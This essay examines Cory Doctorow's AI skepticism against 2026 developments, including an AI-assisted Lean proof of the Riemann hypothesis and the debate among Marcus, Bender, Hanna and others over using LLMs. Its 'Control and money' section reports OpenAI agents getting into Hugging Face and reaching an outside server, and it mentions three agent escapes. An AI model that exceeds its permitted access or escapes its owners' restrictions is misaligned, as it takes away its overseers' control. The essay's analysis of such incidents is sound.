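Part of this quarrel is about facts, and some of them have changed since Doctorow wrote his book. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge had steered the work toward a promising combination of ideas, but wrote that the company's model, Claude, "far outpaced me near the finish line". He published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that the proof was correct.

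The proof bears on Doctorow's claim that a "word-guessing program" will never be more than that. In an interview that Jacobin published three weeks earlier, he said that a language model playing chess will sometimes put a piece on an occupied square because it doesn't know what a chessboard is. He may be right, but Lean rejects an invalid step just as a chess program rejects an illegal move. A model that makes mistakes can still prove a famous theorem if a reliable checker catches them. The proof shows that Doctorow can't infer a low limit on ability from a lack of understanding, though it leaves open whether Claude understands anything.

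*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent safety writer, as saying that people had named this result in advance as a warning sign more often than any other. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work on anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Most of the work Doctorow writes about has no such test. No program can certify a diagnosis or a summer reading list line by line, so a person has to check it, and that person may still become a reverse centaur.

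Doctorow had discussed AI mathematics shortly before the Riemann proof. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems, then withdrew three and revised 14 within a day (Grossman, 2026, *Mathslopapocalypse*). In *Separable*, Doctorow (2026) placed such results among the "extremely flash demos" that AI companies put on to keep investors' money coming, but conceded that only mathematicians could judge them. His main point was that people used to assume that writing had a writer and a proof had a mathematician, and now have to learn to separate the work from the person. All of this may also be true of the Riemann proof, though serving as a demo for investors would not make the proof wrong.

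Ten days after the proof came out, Doctorow wrote about the Singularity, the moment when computers outrun human understanding, in *Personal computing* (2026). He recalled once suggesting to his friend Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularized the idea, that it was really about growing older, when technologists who can no longer keep up decide that nobody could. Vinge laughed and said Doctorow wasn't wrong. The remark is shrewd about the people who fear the Singularity, but it doesn't address the machines themselves.

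Over the summer, Doctorow had written about whether AI can do ordinary jobs, which a famous theorem doesn't settle. In *Why businesses lie about AI*, Doctorow (2026) said there was little evidence that AI was changing everything, and that nothing would change if Trump switched off all of a country's chatbots tomorrow. Later in August, in *Model collapse*, he called AI "demonstrably" unable to do the jobs of the people it had replaced. That may be true of many of them, but he links only to his own earlier post.

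### Control and money

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running unexpectedly got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The incident bears on the claim that fears about controlling AI are marketing. Doctorow subtitled his September post "No, it didn't 'go rogue.'" Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, likewise argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. He blamed the panic on commentators who repeat the industry's stories about its own power.

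Both writers have a point about the word "rogue", which suggests a rebellious mind, but safety writers have all along described systems that follow a logical path to somewhere their owners didn't want them to go. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, also dislikes the word, yet counts three major escapes by AI agents and takes seriously the researchers who want AI development to slow down. Doctorow (2023) had a stronger case in *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*, where he debunked a widely repeated story about an Air Force drone that killed its operator in a simulation. Unlike the Hugging Face incident, the simulation never happened; an officer had presented a thought experiment as a test. Doctorow argued that such stories spread because somebody profits from them.

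Doctorow's financial forecast is harder to test. In his post about the Montreal debate, he described seven companies that make up 35% of the S&P 500 as headed for bankruptcy. He seems to mean the technology giants, most of which make large profits from other businesses, so an AI crash could cost them a great deal without bankrupting them. OpenAI is a better test of whether selling AI can be profitable, and it runs at a heavy loss. That loss fits Doctorow's account, but it can't by itself confirm his claim that each new customer makes it larger.

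Rising AI sales are consistent with Doctorow's argument. In August he compared AI investors to someone betting that the podcaster Joe Rogan can sell millions of dollars' worth of peptides, who need only believe in the salesman. On that theory, high revenue shows only that the pitch works. Renewals would be a better test of whether the software works, because a boss who replaced his staff with software that failed has little reason to pay for it again.

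In late October, Jacobin cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that global investment in AI would soon exceed $1 trillion. Spending on that scale is equally consistent with a bubble and a lasting boom. Doctorow predicts bankruptcies and a third of the stock market wiped out, but he never gave a date, so his prediction can't yet be proved wrong.

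## Doctorow beside Gary Marcus, Emily Bender and those who refuse to use AI

Safety writers and optimists think Doctorow underrates AI, but many of his own readers think he is too easy on it. On 19 February 2026, in the post marking six years of Pluralistic, Doctorow mentioned that he runs each day's text through a language model on his laptop with the instruction "find typos". He uses Ollama, a free program for running such models on an ordinary computer, but doesn't name the model. The model catches three or four typos a day, and about half of what it flags isn't a mistake.

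The typos matter to him because he republishes each post in several places, partly by hand, and can't correct an email once it is sent. He estimates that a typo takes ten times as long to fix once the text has gone through his publishing scripts, ten times longer again after he has posted it, and ten times longer still once he has moved on to something else. At that rate, a one-second correction becomes about 17 minutes of work.

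Doctorow expected complaints and answered them in the same post. He called the refusal to use LLMs because of where they came from "purity culture". He argued that anyone who rejects a technology because its inventors were bad people must also give up silicon chips, since William Shockley, who shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, was a racist. They would also have to give up satellites, because the rockets that launch them descend from one that Wernher von Braun designed and slaves built. Doctorow thought it just as foolish to refuse to run a model at home out of dislike for Sam Altman. He would rather take a technology away from its owners and make free versions of it than try to fix politics by shopping carefully.

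### What the refusers objected to

Hong Minhee, who writes about free software, set out the usual objections to AI in *Acting materialistically in an imperfect world*: it uses enormous amounts of electricity and water, companies collect training data without consent, workers in poorer countries label that data under exploitative conditions, and the results damage shared resources such as open-source software. Hong thought Doctorow had replaced these objections with one that was easier to answer, about Altman's character. Hong also saw a double standard, since Doctorow himself had refused on principle to open an account on the social network Bluesky.

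Hong took that principle to be opposition to one company's control of the network. In August 2025, Doctorow gave a narrower reason, that Bluesky's terms make users surrender the right to sue the company, however it harms them. He planned to join through his own server. He can therefore say that he treats Bluesky and LLMs alike, rejecting the owner's terms and using the technology anyway. But in making this defense he would concede that people can refuse a product because of what it does rather than who made it, as most of the people he accused of purity culture were doing.

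Brennan Kenneth Brown, a blogger in Calgary, made the point more bluntly in *An Open Letter to Cory Doctorow*, four days after Doctorow's post. Brown wrote that people oppose generative AI because of harm it is doing now, and that Doctorow could honestly have said he had weighed that harm against his own use and made a choice. Brown also called Ollama an example of enshittification. According to the letter, the company has investors, its product depends on another open-source program, llama.cpp, and for over a year its releases left out the license notices it owed to that program. If so, Ollama is an odd choice for Doctorow, who coined the word, though he could resolve that objection by switching to llama.cpp.

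Brown is less convincing about the task itself. The letter says ordinary spell-checkers already do it, but Doctorow had given examples they tend to miss, such as "of top of everything else", in which every word is spelled correctly. Brown also cites a study of people who used ChatGPT to help write essays, which has little to do with someone who writes his own and asks a program to look for missing periods.

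Hong also criticized the refusers. Marx wrote that workers needed time to learn to attack the way capitalists used machines rather than the machines themselves, and Hong thinks both sides of this dispute are still judging the machine. Hong would rather ask who owns it, whose labor maintains it, who profits and whether any of that can change. Some refusers assume that reclaiming LLMs requires spending billions of dollars on a rival to GPT. Hong suggests licensing, laws that compel companies to release their models, and publicly funded models, but doesn't claim to know which would work.

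Hong had a personal reason to be wary of refusing to use AI. One critic of Doctorow had apparently set up a website to feed garbage to AI companies' scrapers. Hong's first language is Korean, and conventional machine translation loses the nuances of an essay like the critic's, so Hong copied the text by hand and gave it to a language model. The critic's precaution did very little harm to the AI companies, but it made the essay harder for someone who isn't fluent in English to read.

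Another blogger, Martin Hähnel, doubted that any of this would change what people do. In *A Critique Of A Critique (Of LLMs And Technology Critique In General)*, he argued that software developers with children and mortgages will use AI if their jobs depend on it, and that most people use a big company's service rather than a small model at home. He would try to persuade employers to use fewer tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, because that saves money and some energy. His essay shows that Doctorow had picked an easy case, since nobody makes Doctorow use his typo-catcher and he loses nothing if he deletes it. A programmer whose boss insists on AI has a harder decision, and Doctorow's advice to take over the technology offers little immediate help.

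### Doctorow's second answer

Doctorow returned to the subject at the end of July in *Discernment*. He described his critics as strangers who scolded him and kept moving the goalposts. He wrote that running the model uses no more carbon than blurring a picture in an image editor, and that his network logs show it sends no data to anyone. He posted an essay before and after its corrections to show that the model wasn't writing for him. On training data, he argued that a rule against copying published works to count their elements and the relationships between them would also end search engines, the Internet Archive and the Oxford English Dictionary.

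This addresses privacy and the energy his laptop uses, but not the energy used to train the model or the people who labeled its data. Mike Pennisi, a blogger who rejects generative AI but recommends Doctorow's book, found the same gap in it. In *Errors, Not Hallucinations* (2026), he complained that the book mentions the environmental impact of training only in passing, and brings up the hidden human labor only to show that AI is less capable than it looks. The omission is strange because Doctorow judges a technology by who it does things for and who it does them to. Data labelers are in the second group, and in 2023 he had praised the researchers who study them.

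Doctorow's distinction between a tool and its owners justifies his own habit. He pays the AI companies nothing, gives them no data and doesn't depend on their servers, and one more person running a finished model adds almost nothing to the harm done in making it. But if enough people want free models, companies have a reason to train more of them, with the same electricity and the same badly paid labelers. To answer people who refuse to use AI, Doctorow would have to explain how to make a model decently as well as how to take one over.

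In the more useful part of the July post, Doctorow says he thinks a chatbot helps only people who know enough to throw out its mistakes. He has written more than 30 books, so he can ignore the bad AI suggestions in Microsoft Word, which he says outnumber the good ones by about a hundred to one. He wouldn't ask a chatbot to explain higher mathematics to him, and he thinks students shouldn't learn from one, though a teacher could use it to draft exam questions and then check them. His rule is a little too strict, since a beginner can sometimes check an answer without being able to produce it, for instance by running a program to see if it works. But it improves on his definition of a centaur as someone who chooses the machine, because a person who chooses a tool and can't tell when it is wrong is not much better off than one whose boss imposed it.

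### How the skeptics differ

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided critics of AI into those who think it is real and dangerous and those who think it is fake and useless. He blamed the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for inspiring the second group. Benjamin Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, replied that nearly everything about this was wrong. Marcus has since become even harder to place in either group, as he thinks AI is dangerous because it doesn't work well enough.

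Marcus (2026) set out this view in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* on 9 September. He wrote that LLMs are often spectacularly right but also unpredictably and bafflingly wrong, and that companies are giving them more and more power to affect the world. Search engines and route planners, by contrast, follow fixed rules, and none has ever hacked a website by itself. Marcus doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, because people are too widely scattered and too resilient, but he fears engineered diseases, wars that disinformation starts or worsens, and attacks on infrastructure. He therefore asked the public to boycott generative AI and called for a pause in building it, or at least in releasing it, until it is reliable. He also wants a deal with China. Later that month he argued that leaving safety to the companies was "not enough", according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough'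 for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

Eight days after Marcus called for a pause, Doctorow mocked people in the AI industry who wanted one. In *On the sincerity of AI bosses*, Doctorow (2026) described them as afraid that "the word-guessing program" would wake up and eat the human race. Marcus doesn't expect that to happen. He and Doctorow agree that LLMs are unreliable, but Doctorow concludes that fear of an AI catastrophe is silly, while Marcus concludes that a catastrophe is more likely. Marcus has the better argument here, because a program that misinterprets an instruction can do a lot of damage if it has access to a power grid, whether or not it is clever. Doctorow could reply that whoever gave it access is at fault, but Marcus blames those people too.

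In the same post, Doctorow revised his view that warnings about superintelligence are marketing. On a podcast that week, the writer Cal Newport had argued that AI executives really are terrified of what they are building. Doctorow accepted that many are, but thought they share their boardrooms with cynics who use the scare to sell "modestly useful utility software". This is more believable than his earlier account. It also makes the executives' motives a poor guide to the danger, since sincere and cynical executives may give the same warning.

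The podcast was *Better Offline*, whose host, Ed Zitron, is best known for attacking the finances of AI companies. He is Doctorow's closest ally on that subject. In a passage that Pennisi quotes from the book, Doctorow borrows Zitron's phrase "dogshit unit economics" to argue that AI companies lose more money as they grow.

On superintelligence, Doctorow is closer to the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025). They reject even the term "AI" and put it in quotation marks. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney's *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026) quotes the book's claim that doomers and boosters are two sides of one coin, because both believe that AI is inevitable and will be powerful and autonomous. It describes the evidence for the doomers' scenarios as thin or nonexistent. Doctorow said much the same about the two camps in 2023.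 He still uses the term "AI", but he shares some of their doubts about it. He told Jacobin that since the 1950s people have applied it to something different every five to ten years, and stop using it for a technology once they see that the technology works without a conscious mind.

Bender and colleagues published their reading list on 17 September, the same day as Doctorow's post about AI bosses. Both recommended *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker's book about the ideas behind Silicon Valley's hopes and fears. The list leaves out Doctorow, Marcus and Zitron. The compilers say it isn't exhaustive, so the omissions don't prove hostility, but their choices show different interests. They recommend books on eugenics, fascism and organizing tech workers, and none mainly about stock prices. They don't tell readers whether to use the tools. Hähnel had a similar problem with *The AI Con*, which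 he finished thinking "Now What?"

Doctorow also often calls AI "a normal technology", linking to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. He means that AI is useful for some things and harmful for others. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so their view allows for much bigger changes than the handful of plug-ins Doctorow expects to remain after the crash.

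| | Doctorow | Marcus | Bender and Hanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can LLMs do? | Help experts who can spot the errors, but not replace them | A lot, but never reliably | Far less than the name "AI" suggests |
| Is existential risk real? | No | Extinction is unlikely, but catastrophe is a real risk | They see little or no evidence for it |
| Should people use the tools? | Yes, if they choose to and know the subject | No, until AI is reliable | Their reading list doesn't say |
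| What should be done? | Burst the bubble, organize workers and make free versions | Boycott, pause, regulate and develop other methods | Resist the hype and organize tech workers |

The disagreement about using the tools is smaller than it looks. Doctorow objects to people who treat careful shopping as all there is to politics, but Marcus's boycott has demands and would end when the companies met them. It would also take money from the companies, which should appeal to Doctorow, who judges criticism of AI by whether it helps burst the bubble. The tool he uses to catch typos wouldn't undermine the boycott, since it earns those companies nothing.

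### Which arguments need AI to stay weak

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026), a technical skeptic, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but credited much of it to Alpöge's guidance, the proof checker Lean and a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean. Biology and business have no comparable library. He compared the proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which impressed everyone but led to little outside chess.

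The comparison with Deep Blue is weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people also use Claude to write software and translate essays. Marcus can fit the proof into his theory because he has long argued for combining neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he argued that the big companies have quietly begun to do this, for example in the programming tool Claude Code. If such hybrids succeed, he will have been right about LLMs, but workers could still lose their jobs to the hybrids.

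Marcus says his objection is conditional, and he would end the pause if the companies made AI trustworthy. Some of his other complaints would remain, including surveillance, deepfake pornography and the use of artists' work without payment, which he lists in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026). Better software could make all of these worse. He also notes that AI has so far affected jobs less than some people expected. Capable AI would do more damage to Bender and Hanna's argument, because their case against doomers and boosters depends on denying that the technology will be powerful, though their concerns about who does the work and who holds the power would still apply.

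Doctorow's most repeated claim, that AI can't do your job, and his dismissal of superintelligence both depend on AI staying weak. His advice about discernment depends on AI continuing to make errors that machines can't easily catch, but in mathematics they now can.

Doctorow's point about the boss and the AI company splitting a fired worker's salary, which Willison (2025) highlighted from the Washington lecture, doesn't depend on AI being bad at the job. If the software can do the work, the boss has even more reason to buy it, and the fired worker can't hope to be rehired when it fails.

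The reverse centaur would also persist if AI improved a good deal. Doctorow's imaginary radiologist checks 1,000 scans a day. If the software gets 1% wrong, the radiologist encounters about ten errors a day and has some reason to stay alert. If it gets 0.01% wrong, an error turns up once every ten days, and the radiologist will probably miss it and take the blame. The better software could leave the radiologist in a worse position, even though patients would be much better off with a hundredth as many mistakes to catch.

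Part of the bubble argument could hold even if AI products were excellent. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, recalls warning in 2023 that AI companies were all using similar methods and data, so none could keep a lead and price wars would erode their profits. Companies selling equally good software might undercut one another until customers got most of the benefit and investors got very little. Doctorow's other reason to expect a crash, that customers will find out the software can't do the work, would no longer apply. Marcus also admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected, so even a skeptic with a sound argument about profits can be wrong about the timing by years.

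Doctorow's plan to take AI away from its owners depends on small free models continuing to improve. If they do, more people can run AI on their own computers, as he does to catch typos, and ignore the big companies. If the best AI needs a data center to run, a free copy won't be much use on a laptop, and whoever owns the data center will still set the terms.
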